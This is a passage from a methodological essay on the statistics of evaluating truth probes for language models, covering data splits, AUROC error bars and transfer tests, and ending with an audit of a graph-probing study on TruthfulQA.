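CHARM beats simpler methods by 0.010 to 0.018 AUROC, which is about the standard error of an AUROC measured on 1,000 items. Most small studies test on far fewer items, so how they split the data and count their attempts can matter as much as the baseline they choose.

### Keeping related items together

A grouped split keeps all items from one question, template or entity on the same side of the split. Suppose a study samples ten answers to each of 100 questions, and the model answers correctly nine times in ten on the 50 easy questions and one time in ten on the 50 hard ones. If a random split puts 80% of the 1,000 answers in the training set, nearly every test answer will have other answers to the same question in the training set. A probe that only identifies the question and predicts its most common label then reaches an AUROC of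 0.90. Splitting by question removes this advantage, because no test question appears in the training set.

A random split can also lower a score. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 2,850 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Probes trained on a random 70% of these data did worse on the remaining 30% than probes trained on simple factual statements. The two answers to a question always have opposite labels, so if the split separated them, a probe that recognised the question would have predicted the wrong label. A grouped split would show whether this explains the result.

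The right way to group examples before splitting them depends on the claim. Splitting by question supports a claim about new questions on familiar topics, but a claim about unfamiliar topics requires holding out whole topics, as Azaria and Mitchell did. In statement datasets, the true, false and negated statements about one city belong in the same split.

### Choosing settings without the test set

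The layer, token position, penalty and threshold all have to come from the training data. Nested cross-validation does this without giving up a large part of a small dataset:

1. Divide the groups into five outer folds and set one aside for testing.
2. Divide the remaining groups into inner folds. Train every combination of layer, position and penalty on all but one inner fold, score it on that fold, and repeat for each inner fold.
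3. Pick the combination with the best average score, set the threshold from the inner-fold scores, and retrain on everything outside the test fold.
4. Score the test fold once, then repeat the procedure for the other four outer folds.

The selected layer may differ between folds, so the final score measures the whole procedure rather than one layer. AUROC should be computed within each outer fold and then averaged, because outputs from separately trained probes may not be on the same scale.

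Picking the layer by its test score can produce a respectable result from nothing. On 100 balanced items, the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 32 independent, normally distributed values lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 guessing layers should score about

$$0.50 + 2.07 \times 0.05 \approx 0.60$$

The corresponding AUROC is 0.62. Trying five token positions at every layer gives 160 candidates and raises the expected accuracy to 0.63 if all are independent. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar activations and tend to make the same errors. If the scores of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.8$, the best of 32 layers should score about 0.55.

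The same effect can make a probe appear to beat a baseline when it is no more accurate. Suppose a text classifier and the probes at all 32 layers each have a true accuracy of 0.80. On 100 items, the best layer's probe should score about 0.88 if the layers are independent, or 0.84 if their correlation is 0.8, while a text classifier with only one setting averages 0.80.

If a study has already chosen its layer on the test set, a permutation test can show how much of the score could come from the search. The researchers shuffle the labels, rerun the entire search, including the choice of layer, and record the best score. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the distribution of best scores when there is no signal. Comparing the original score with this distribution shows only whether the probe beats chance, so a comparison with a baseline still needs fresh test data or nested selection.

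### How precise an AUROC is

Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_1$ positive and $n_2$ negative items, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_2-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_2}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random positive items both score higher than one random negative item. $Q_2$ approximates the probability that one random positive item scores higher than both of two random negative items. These terms are needed because the positive-negative pairs compared in an AUROC share items, so they are not independent.

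At $A = 0.80$, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. With 50 items in each class, the numerator is $0.16 + 49 \times 0.027 + 49 \times 0.071 = 4.95$. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives 0.045. These are the results for other test sets:

| Positive items | Negative items | Standard error at an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.086 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.022 |
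| 500 | 500 | 0.014 |

The size of the rarer class limits the precision of an AUROC estimate. CRV's Boolean test set has about 25,000 reasoning steps, but only about 50 of them are errors, so its AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of 0.04, about the same as on 150 items split evenly between the two classes.

### Comparing two detectors on the same items

The error of a difference depends on how strongly the two estimates are correlated. Two detectors tested on the same items usually find the same ones hard, so part of their sampling error cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for average scores, and it also holds for two AUROCs if $r$ is the correlation between the estimates:

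$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

If both standard errors are 0.045 and $r = 0.5$, the difference also has a standard error of 0.045. A gap of 0.05 on 100 items is then about one standard error and could easily be chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% level, a study needs the gap to be 2.8 standard errors. These are the approximate numbers of balanced test items required when both AUROCs are near 0.80:

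| True gap | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7,700 | 3,800 | 1,500 |
| 0.05 | 1,200 | 620 | 250 |
| 0.10 | 310 | 160 | 60 |

With 80 test items and a correlation of 0.5, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.14 or more. Few of the gaps between competent detectors in the previous sections are that large.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, though the value depends on the detectors. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares a paired test of accuracy with an unpaired sample-size formula for 40 pairs of language models. The median efficiency gain was a factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53 if both models' scores have equal variance. The correlation is probably higher for two probes on neighbouring layers and lower for a probe and a length baseline.

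With the paired bootstrap, researchers don't have to guess the correlation. They draw test questions at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original test set, keeping all the items of each drawn question. They compute both detectors' AUROCs on this sample and record the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the differences is an approximate 95% interval. Drawing a separate sample for each detector would lose the benefit of pairing.

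A paired permutation test instead estimates how often a gap this large would occur if the two detectors were interchangeable. Researchers convert each detector's scores to ranks to put them on the same scale, then swap the two detectors' ranks on a random half of the questions and recompute the gap. They repeat the swap many times. The p-value is the share of datasets, including the real one, with a gap at least as large as the real gap.

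McNemar's test compares two detectors' accuracy without simulation, using only the items on which they disagree. Suppose that, of 80 independent items, the probe alone gets 12 right and the baseline alone gets 5 right. The probe leads by almost nine percentage points, but 17 fair coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven 14% of the time.

All three methods treat the trained detectors as fixed, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with a different set of 280 training items. Repeated splits can estimate this. Variation across seeds often reflects little of either source of error. A logistic regression trained to convergence gives practically the same result for every seed, so its standard deviation over seeds can be close to zero even when the AUROC is uncertain by 0.05. According to the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026),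 a paper should state clearly which variation an error bar captures, how it was calculated, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

### Clustered items and small samples

When several test items share a question or passage, the ordinary standard error is usually too small. Miller recommends a clustered version for average scores. With $s_{i,c}$ for the score on item $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar{s}$ for the overall mean and $n$ for the number of items, it is

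$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

When items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, squaring the total for each cluster gives a larger standard error than the ordinary formula. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

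In the earlier example of 100 questions with ten answers each, the correctness labels of two answers to the same question correlate at 0.64. The variance of the model's estimated accuracy is then $1 + 9 \times 0.64 = 6.8$ times as large as for independent answers, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 148 independent ones. For AUROC, a bootstrap that resamples whole questions accounts for this correlation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples this way because its paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites Messing, who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

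Current guidance conflicts on how well the standard formulas work on small samples. Miller bases them on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many items approximately normal, and sees no need for the bootstrap unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested intervals based on the theorem on simulated evaluations with known accuracies. With 100 independent items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their nominal coverage, as did clustered intervals on small samples. The normal interval fails most visibly when measured accuracy is near 0 or 1. If a detector gets 20 of 20 items right, the normal interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson and Bayesian intervals.

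For accuracy on fewer than a few hundred items, the Wilson interval is better and takes one line of code. AUROC averages over pairs rather than items, which makes it a complicated estimator even by Miller's standard, so the bootstrap is a reasonable default. The simulations suggest that the bootstrap interval may be somewhat too narrow on 80 items, so a lead whose interval only just excludes zero is weak evidence.

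### Transfer tests for probes and baselines

A precise score on one dataset does not show that a detector works on others. In a transfer test, researchers train every detector, including the baselines, on the source dataset and choose its settings, sign and threshold there, without using target labels. If a text classifier transfers as well as the probe, this suggests that the datasets share a cue in their wording. For scores that need no training, the threshold and any worked examples must still come from the source.

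Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, show how much the comparison can change. They trained probes for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on eight other datasets:

| Detector | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Average on eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |
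| Difference-of-means probe | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Asking the model for a verdict | 63.0% | 63.3% |

The logistic regression probe leads the model's own verdict by 19 points on TruthfulQA but trails it by 9 points on other data. A study that tested the probe but not the model's verdict on new data would have missed the 9-point deficit.

They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested on three other types. The difference-of-means probe reached 70.5%, compared with 64.8% for the model's verdict and 60.9% for the probability of the answer. They tuned the probes only on the training tasks and also took the baselines' examples and thresholds from tasks outside the test set, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The number of tasks mattered more than the number of items, as ten items per dataset worked about as well as 800.

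For a claim about new datasets, the dataset is the unit of sampling. The probe's lead over the verdict ranges from 0.9 to 16.5 points across the eight test sets. Treating these as independent gives an average lead of 5.7 points with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 10.1. For LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the same calculation gives a lead of 0.7 points and an interval from −2.3 to 3.7. (The paper's printed averages imply 1.2 points, but its average for the verdict does not match the individual scores.)

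The study by Liu, Chen and colleagues needs a text-only baseline, which it lacks. When a dataset had no wrong answers, they mostly used GPT-4-turbo to write them, so wrong answers in many datasets may share a style that correct ones lack. A text classifier trained on the same 41 datasets would show whether that style helps distinguish correct from wrong answers on the new tasks.

### Negation and the dispute over failed transfer

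A probe that fails to transfer may have learned a shortcut that works only on the source data. Or the model may represent truth differently in the new setting, in which case a better probe trained on the source data would not help. Negation has been the main test case for these two explanations.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued for a shortcut. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, trained it on affirmative statements about other topics, and tested it on scientific facts and their negations. They then added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data:

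| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

A detector that ignored the word "not" would have an accuracy of about 0.18 on negations, because it would be right on a negation only when it was wrong on the affirmative version. The probes' accuracy fell between that and chance, so they seem to have picked up a mixture of signals. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training sets. They reported the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer, which can inflate scores and so cannot explain accuracy below chance.

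Bao and colleagues blame the model instead. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models. The kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models, but the model mattered:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
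| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The trend supports their view, but they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. By that standard, a probe that guesses at random would succeed on at least four of six topics about a third of the time. It would fail on all six only once in 64 times, so the result for Llama-2-7B suggests its rankings were reversed rather than random. A mean AUROC with an interval over topics would be more informative than the number of successes.

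### Retraining on the altered text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the model's representation more directly by training a new probe on each altered version of the text, so a low score cannot come from applying a probe to text unlike its training data. They used ten models and four datasets, and altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering the clauses, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They used perplexity to measure how unusual the altered statements were.

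On Azaria and Mitchell's unaltered statements, a linear probe, a neural-network probe and P(True) all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. All three got worse as typos, punctuation and reordering raised the statements' perplexity. Translation lowered the probes' scores without raising perplexity. Negation lowered P(True)'s score but didn't harm either retrained probe. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute earlier failures on negation to the trained probes, and failures under the other changes to brittle representations.

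The second conclusion needs some caution. The paper chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for the altered versions, but the best layer for English need not be the best for Spanish. It also drew the cross-validation folds at random, so statements about the same element or city could appear in both the training and test data. Errors in the machine translation would also lower scores. The effect varies greatly between models: the neural-network probe's slope of AUROC against perplexity was −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B but −0.07 ± 0.07 for Gemma-3-4B. The sizes of these slopes are hard to compare, because the paper calls them standardised, yet a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot go below −1.

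Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, offer geometric evidence that representations change with context. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false completion from that for a true one, both with and without a relevant document in the prompt. In four models, the two difference vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and more closely aligned in middle layers, but the average angle never reached zero. Noise could account for some of that angle. If two vectors share the same truth signal and each also contains independent noise as large as the signal, the expected angle between them is about 60 degrees. Comparing two paraphrases without any document would show how large the angle is when only the wording changes. Adarsh and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained without the document works when the document is present.

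### The experiment that separates the two explanations

Retraining alone cannot settle why an old probe failed. Consider a toy model in which the first number of an activation encodes whether the statement is true, and the second encodes, twice as strongly, whether the claim would be true without its "not":

| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) |
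| Negated, true | (1, −2) |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements has weights (2, 4). It scores true negated statements at −6 and false ones at 6, so it gets every negation wrong. Retrained on negations, it has weights (2, −4) and gets them all right. Trained on both forms, it has weights (2, 0) and correctly classifies true and false statements of each form. The model had a signal for truth that was stable across both forms, but the first probe combined it with a feature whose relation to truth reverses under negation.

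If we remove the first number, the probe trained on affirmative statements still fails on negations, and the probe retrained on negations still succeeds on them. But the probe trained on both forms now has weights of zero, because no single direction works for both. Joint training therefore shows whether such a direction exists, which retraining on negations alone does not.

With thousands of dimensions, a joint probe can also succeed by adding up two unrelated directions, one for each form. The full experiment therefore tests it on a third form that was absent from training, such as two claims joined by "or". All tests use the same model and facts held out from training, and a text-only baseline goes through the same steps. If the probes beat that baseline, the results have these readings:

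| Probe retrained on the new form | Joint probe on a third form | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Not needed | The probe cannot read truth from the model's activations for the new form |
| High | High | The forms share a signal, and the old probe relied on a shortcut |
| High | Near chance | The model represents truth differently in different forms |

Published results on negation in Llama-3.1-8B favour a shortcut. Haller and colleagues' retrained probes did well on negated statements, and when Bao and colleagues trained on affirmative and negated statements together, every probe scored above chance on claims joined by "and" or "or". However, the two studies used different versions of the model, and scoring above chance is weak evidence, so a small group could usefully run the whole sequence of tests on one model. Detecting a five-point loss from joint training would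 again take several hundred test items, because it requires comparing two probes on the same data.

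## A worked audit: graph probing on TruthfulQA

The neuron graphs described earlier come from *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. A team from MIT, New York University, Tsinghua University and Harvard released the paper in June 2025 and last revised it in January 2026. One of its experiments tests whether these graphs separate true answers from false ones. The experiment uses one dataset and three small models, so a small group could repeat it and add the missing baselines.

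### What the team did and found

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) contains 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, with true and false answers to each. The graph probing study joined each question to each of its answers, producing 5,918 texts, and used 80% for training and 20% (1,184) for testing. It ran the texts through GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, computed the correlation between every pair of neurons in a layer, and trained a probe on the resulting matrix.

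The graph probe was compared with four methods: a small neural network on the last token's activation; HaMI, a detector that learns which tokens to use; CCS, the label-free method described earlier; and CRC, a variant of CCS. The team reports gains of up to 9.73%. None of the four is a text-only or output baseline. CCS and CRC learn their directions without labels, so the comparison that matters is with the better of the neural network and HaMI.

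The experiment is a short application at the end of a larger study, in which the team predicted a text's perplexity from the graph. Those texts came from web pages and had 256 to 1,024 tokens. This is the share of the variation in perplexity that each probe explained ($R^2$):

| Model | Activation, linear | Activation, neural network | Graph, linear | Graph, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
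| GPT-2 | 0.399 | 0.393 | 0.852 | 0.906 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.415 | 0.430 | 0.861 | 0.893 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.423 | 0.404 | 0.864 | 0.910 |

These gaps are far too large to be chance. They also suggest another explanation for the TruthfulQA result, because a probe that detects how predictable a text is may not need to detect whether it is true.

### More tokens and more weights

The graph probe uses the activations of every token, while the neural-network probe uses only the last token's. HaMI narrows this difference, but it has its own training procedure, so comparing it with the graph probe doesn't isolate the effect of the graph.

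GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have 768 neurons per layer, so their matrices have 768² = 589,824 entries, compared with 768 numbers in one activation. That ratio exaggerates the extra information. The matrix is symmetric and has ones on its diagonal, which leaves at most 294,528 distinct off-diagonal values, all computed from the activations of the text's tokens. A 30-token text has 23,040 activation values per layer, 30 times as many as the last-token probe receives.

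A little algebra shows what a linear probe does with these entries. Take the activation of token $k$, subtract each neuron's mean over the text, divide by its standard deviation over the text, and call the result $z_k$. The correlation between neurons $i$ and $j$ is then the average of $z_{ki} z_{kj}$ over the $t$ tokens. A linear probe with weights $W$ on the correlation matrix therefore computes

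$$b + \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, r_{ij} = b + \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=1}^{t} z_k^{\top} W z_k$$

The right-hand side averages a quadratic score for each token over the text and contains no graph. The linear graph probe thus differs from a last-token linear probe in three ways, any of which could produce a gain: it pools all tokens, multiplies pairs of neurons, and rescales each neuron within each text.

Correlations between neurons can carry information that their average activations lack. If two neurons both have the value 1 at the first token and 3 at the second, their correlation is 1. If one of them has 3 and then 1 instead, the correlation is −1. Each neuron's average is 2 in both cases. Correlation, in turn, discards each neuron's mean, so the two inputs complement each other. The right test of the paper's claim is therefore whether adding the graph improves a probe on pooled activations.

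The number of entries also affects training. The paper's appendix says the graph probes for the perplexity task were trained with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 16, at most 100 epochs and no dropout. It gives no separate settings for TruthfulQA. One early step of Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, so it can change a probe's score by up to the learning rate times the sum of the absolute inputs. This maximum change is about 0.9 for 589,824 correlations averaging 0.15 in size, and less than 0.01 for 768 activations averaging 1 in size. An activation probe trained at the graph probe's learning rate would therefore learn over a hundred times more slowly, and training might end before it converged. A logistic regression trained to convergence, with its penalty chosen on validation data, avoids this problem.

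### How text length leaks into the graph

As mentioned earlier, chance correlations between neurons are stronger in short texts. To find their average size, suppose that two neurons are unrelated, so that every ordering of one neuron's values against the other's is equally likely. Their correlation then has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/(t-1)$ over $t$ tokens. The mean absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which gives

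$$\mathbb{E}\,|r| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (t-1)}}$$

| Tokens in the text | Mean absolute correlation of unrelated neurons |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 0.02 |

A single pair of neurons predicts text length poorly, but averaging over 294,528 pairs removes much of the noise. The effect is strongest for short texts such as a TruthfulQA question and answer. Keeping only the strongest 1% of links, as in some of the team's perplexity experiments, still leaks information about length, because the strongest links are also stronger in short texts.

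A linear probe can't use this average, because positive and negative correlations between unrelated neurons cancel out at every length. Two hidden units in a neural network can compute $\max(r, 0)$ and $\max(-r, 0)$, which sum to $|r|$, so the network can use the average.

Linear probes can also pick up text length from the first token, where language models often give a few neurons extreme values. If two neurons both have the value $a$ there and independent noise with a variance of 1 elsewhere, their correlation over $t$ tokens is roughly $a^2/(a^2 + t)$. For $a = 10$, the correlation falls from 0.91 at 10 tokens to 0.71 at 40, so a single weight on it is enough to rank texts by length.

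Researchers can measure the leak by independently shuffling each neuron's values across the tokens of a text, then recomputing the correlations and retraining the probe. Shuffling preserves the number of tokens and each neuron's set of values but removes the relations between neurons. If the retrained probe still beats chance, its score comes mainly from length.

### Answers that share a question

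Each question has on average 5,918/817 = 7.2 answers. The paper does not state whether the team split the data by question or by text. If the team split it by text, the probability that a test text has no other answer to its question in the training set is $0.2^{m-1}$, where $m$ is the number of answers to that question. For seven answers this is 0.00006, so we would expect nearly all of the 1,184 test texts to share a question with at least one training text. A typical test text would share its question with about five.

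Recognising the question helps only a little here, because each question has both true and false answers. The wording of the other answers is more useful. In an invented example, a question about swallowed apple seeds might have the false answers "A tree grows in your stomach" and "An apple tree starts to grow inside you", and the true answers "They pass through you" and "Nothing, they leave your body undigested". A classifier that finds the most similar training answer to the same question and copies its label would do well without using any information about what happens to swallowed seeds. If a test answer has two paraphrases, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 96%.

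The graph appears well suited to this kind of matching. In another of the team's experiments, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B's graphs classified questions into ten academic subjects and beat the activation probe by 9.39% on average. If graphs identify a text's topic better than activations do, a split by text could favour the graph probe even though all methods train on the same items.

Holding out whole questions removes this advantage. It would leave about 654 questions for training and 163 for testing, and would not require rerunning the language models. A referee looking for the split rule could start with the team's released code.

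### Cues in the wording of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA's answers also contain cues that work on new questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The tree chooses among a question's answers, while the graph probe judges one text at a time, so 79.6% is not a minimum that the probe should beat. If the data are split by text, though, the probe can learn from other labelled answers to the same question.

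In January 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* introduced a revised version that pairs one true answer with one false answer per question and matches their format and length where possible. That version would have 1,634 texts. The team's 5,918 texts come from the longer lists of answers, which are not matched in this way.

The matched pairs still contain cues. According to *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. True answers are also slightly longer and more hedged. A rule that labels an answer true whenever it opens with a negation would have a balanced accuracy of

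$$\frac{0.25 + 0.94}{2} = 0.595$$

This is 9.5 points above chance using only one word, about the size of the team's largest gain. The percentages may differ in the longer lists, but counting the opening words there takes minutes. The cue could also favour the graph probe, because the opening word contributes directly to every correlation, while a last-token probe can use it only if the model carries information about it to the end of the text. A text classifier trained on the answers, with the first word as a separate feature, would show how much accuracy such cues provide.

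### Truth, likelihood and the word "hallucination"

The perplexity results make an output baseline essential. TruthfulQA's false answers repeat popular misconceptions, so a language model may assign them high probability. A commenter on *How well do truth probes generalise?* treats TruthfulQA as roughly a dataset in which truth and likelihood are unrelated or negatively related. If the relation is negative, an untrained rule that labels likely text as true would fail, but a supervised probe could still use likelihood by learning a negative weight for it.

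The graph's information about likelihood may depend little on what the model has learned. An earlier version of the paper tracked Pythia-160M through its training and found that graphs already predicted perplexity to some extent after 8 of more than 143,000 steps. The model could barely predict text then, with an average perplexity of about 43,000. The probe's target was the early model's own perplexity, which probably depended on little more than which tokens the text contained. Even so, this result makes it important to run the TruthfulQA experiment on an untrained network.

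The team describes the task as hallucination detection, but GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen did not write the answers. The label records whether a supplied text is true (statement truth), not whether the model answered correctly (answer correctness). The result may not extend to text that models generate. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* partly confirmed earlier findings on truth probes, but found that generalising to such text remained difficult. To support a claim about hallucination, the team would have to let each model answer the questions, grade the answers and train new probes. Models this small may give few correct answers, which would make the AUROC less precise.

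### How much of the gain chance could explain

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the largest gain, which is 9.73 points. At an accuracy of about 0.70 on 1,184 texts, each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the difference between two uncorrelated scores has a standard error of 1.9 points, about a fifth of the gain.

The 130.4% improvement the paper reports for perplexity is relative (the rise from 0.393 to 0.906 for GPT-2, divided by 0.393), so its other percentages may be too. A relative gain of 9.73% over an accuracy of 0.65 would be 6.3 points, which is still more than three standard errors.

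Clustering weakens the evidence only moderately. Suppose that a detector's successes on two answers to the same question correlate at 0.2. With a split by text, clustering raises the standard error of the difference from 1.9 to 2.1 points, because each test item shares its question with about 1.2 other test items on average. With a split by question, it raises the standard error to about 2.8 points, because the test set contains all the answers to each of its questions.

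The paper doesn't mention a validation set, so the researchers may have picked the best layer by its test score, which would also inflate the result slightly. If they chose from 12 layers whose scores correlated at 0.8, chance would raise the best score by about one point. That would matter for a lead of two points but not for one of nine. The extra tokens, the shared questions and the wording are larger threats because they affect every test item in the same direction, and no confidence interval accounts for them.

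The team calls the experiment a proof of concept, and most of its paper concerns perplexity and the effects of changing highly connected neurons. By that standard, the results justify a follow-up, but they do not yet show that connections between neurons are a better guide to truth than the activations they are computed from.

### Word-vector controls in the vision-language study

A follow-up by an overlapping group adds two of the missing controls. He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to models that take an image and text together. They used 2,110 examples from MHaluBench, half faithful and half hallucinated. Each example joins a question to a supplied answer. They trained a graph neural network on the correlations and compared it with two linear classifiers, one on the average word2vec vector of the question and answer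 (word2vec assigns each word a fixed vector based on its usual contexts) and one on the number of tokens:

| Accuracy | InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word vector | 0.664 | 0.654 | 0.649 |
| Number of tokens | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.642 |
| Graph | 0.789 | 0.910 | 0.908 |

The graph leads by 12 to 26 points. The test set has about 422 examples, so sampling error can't explain this gap. He et al. report the best test score over all training epochs, which inflates accuracy, but probably by only a point or two.

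The word-vector control makes it unlikely that topic or a few telltale words account for the whole score. But averaging the vectors discards word order, so the classifier gets the same input whether "No" opens an answer or appears later in it. A linear classifier on the average also can't detect whether the answer fits the question. An n-gram classifier or a small fine-tuned text model would be a stronger test.

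The length control rules out less. The three models received the same examples, so token counts should predict the label about equally well for all of them. InternVL3's accuracy is exactly 0.500, which is what a classifier gets on balanced data by giving every example the same label. This suggests that the run failed to train. On the other two models, length alone predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.63 to 0.64. A linear classifier can learn only that answers become steadily more or less likely to be true as they get longer, while a graph network could also learn that both very short and very long answers tend to be false.

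Neither control tests whether graphs add information beyond what activations provide. The hallucination comparison has no activation probe, and the linear probes elsewhere in the study use the graph representation. Because the split is random, the same question or image may also appear in both the training and test sets. An easy additional test would be to replace each image with an unrelated one and retrain the detector. If accuracy stayed near 0.91, the graph would be capturing something in the text, since nobody can judge whether an answer is faithful to an image without seeing that image.

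He et al. present the result as evidence that the graphs are informative; they don't present the method as a competitive detector. They also found that zeroing the 1% most connected neurons reduced accuracy on other visual tasks more than zeroing the most active ones. This is evidence that the most connected neurons matter to the model's output, but it doesn't bear directly on truthfulness.

### Six cheap runs that would settle most of this

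The original experiment needs little computation. The 5,918 texts average 30 tokens each, or about 180,000 in total. GPT-2's activations for them take about 0.5 GB per layer, compared with 14 GB for the full correlation matrices, so it is better to store the activations and compute the graphs when needed. Every run below should be tested on whole held-out questions, with settings chosen on the training questions.

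| Run | What it requires | Result that would weaken the graph claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the published comparison with whole questions held out | Retraining on stored activations | The graph's lead mostly disappears, so it came from other answers to the same questions | The lead stays about the same on new questions |
| Classify n-grams and the first word, for the answer alone and with the question | Minutes on a laptop, no language model | The text classifier matches the graph, so wording is enough to explain the score | The graph adds several points to the text classifier |
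| Train a classifier on length, perplexity and the lowest token probability | One pass through each model | Adding the graph brings no gain, so it may only measure how long and how likely the text is | Adding the graph brings a clear gain |
| Train probes on the mean and standard deviation of each neuron over all tokens, and an attention probe | Stored activations | These match the graph, so the gain came from using more tokens | Pooled activations and graph together beat pooled activations alone |
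| Shuffle each neuron's values among the tokens, rebuild the graphs and retrain | Stored activations | The score barely falls, so relations between neurons contribute little | The score drops to chance, so length alone does not explain it |
| Build the graphs from untrained networks with several random initialisations | One pass through each network | The score stays close to the trained model's, so the graph mainly reflects the text | The trained model does much better, so its training matters, though perhaps not through truth |
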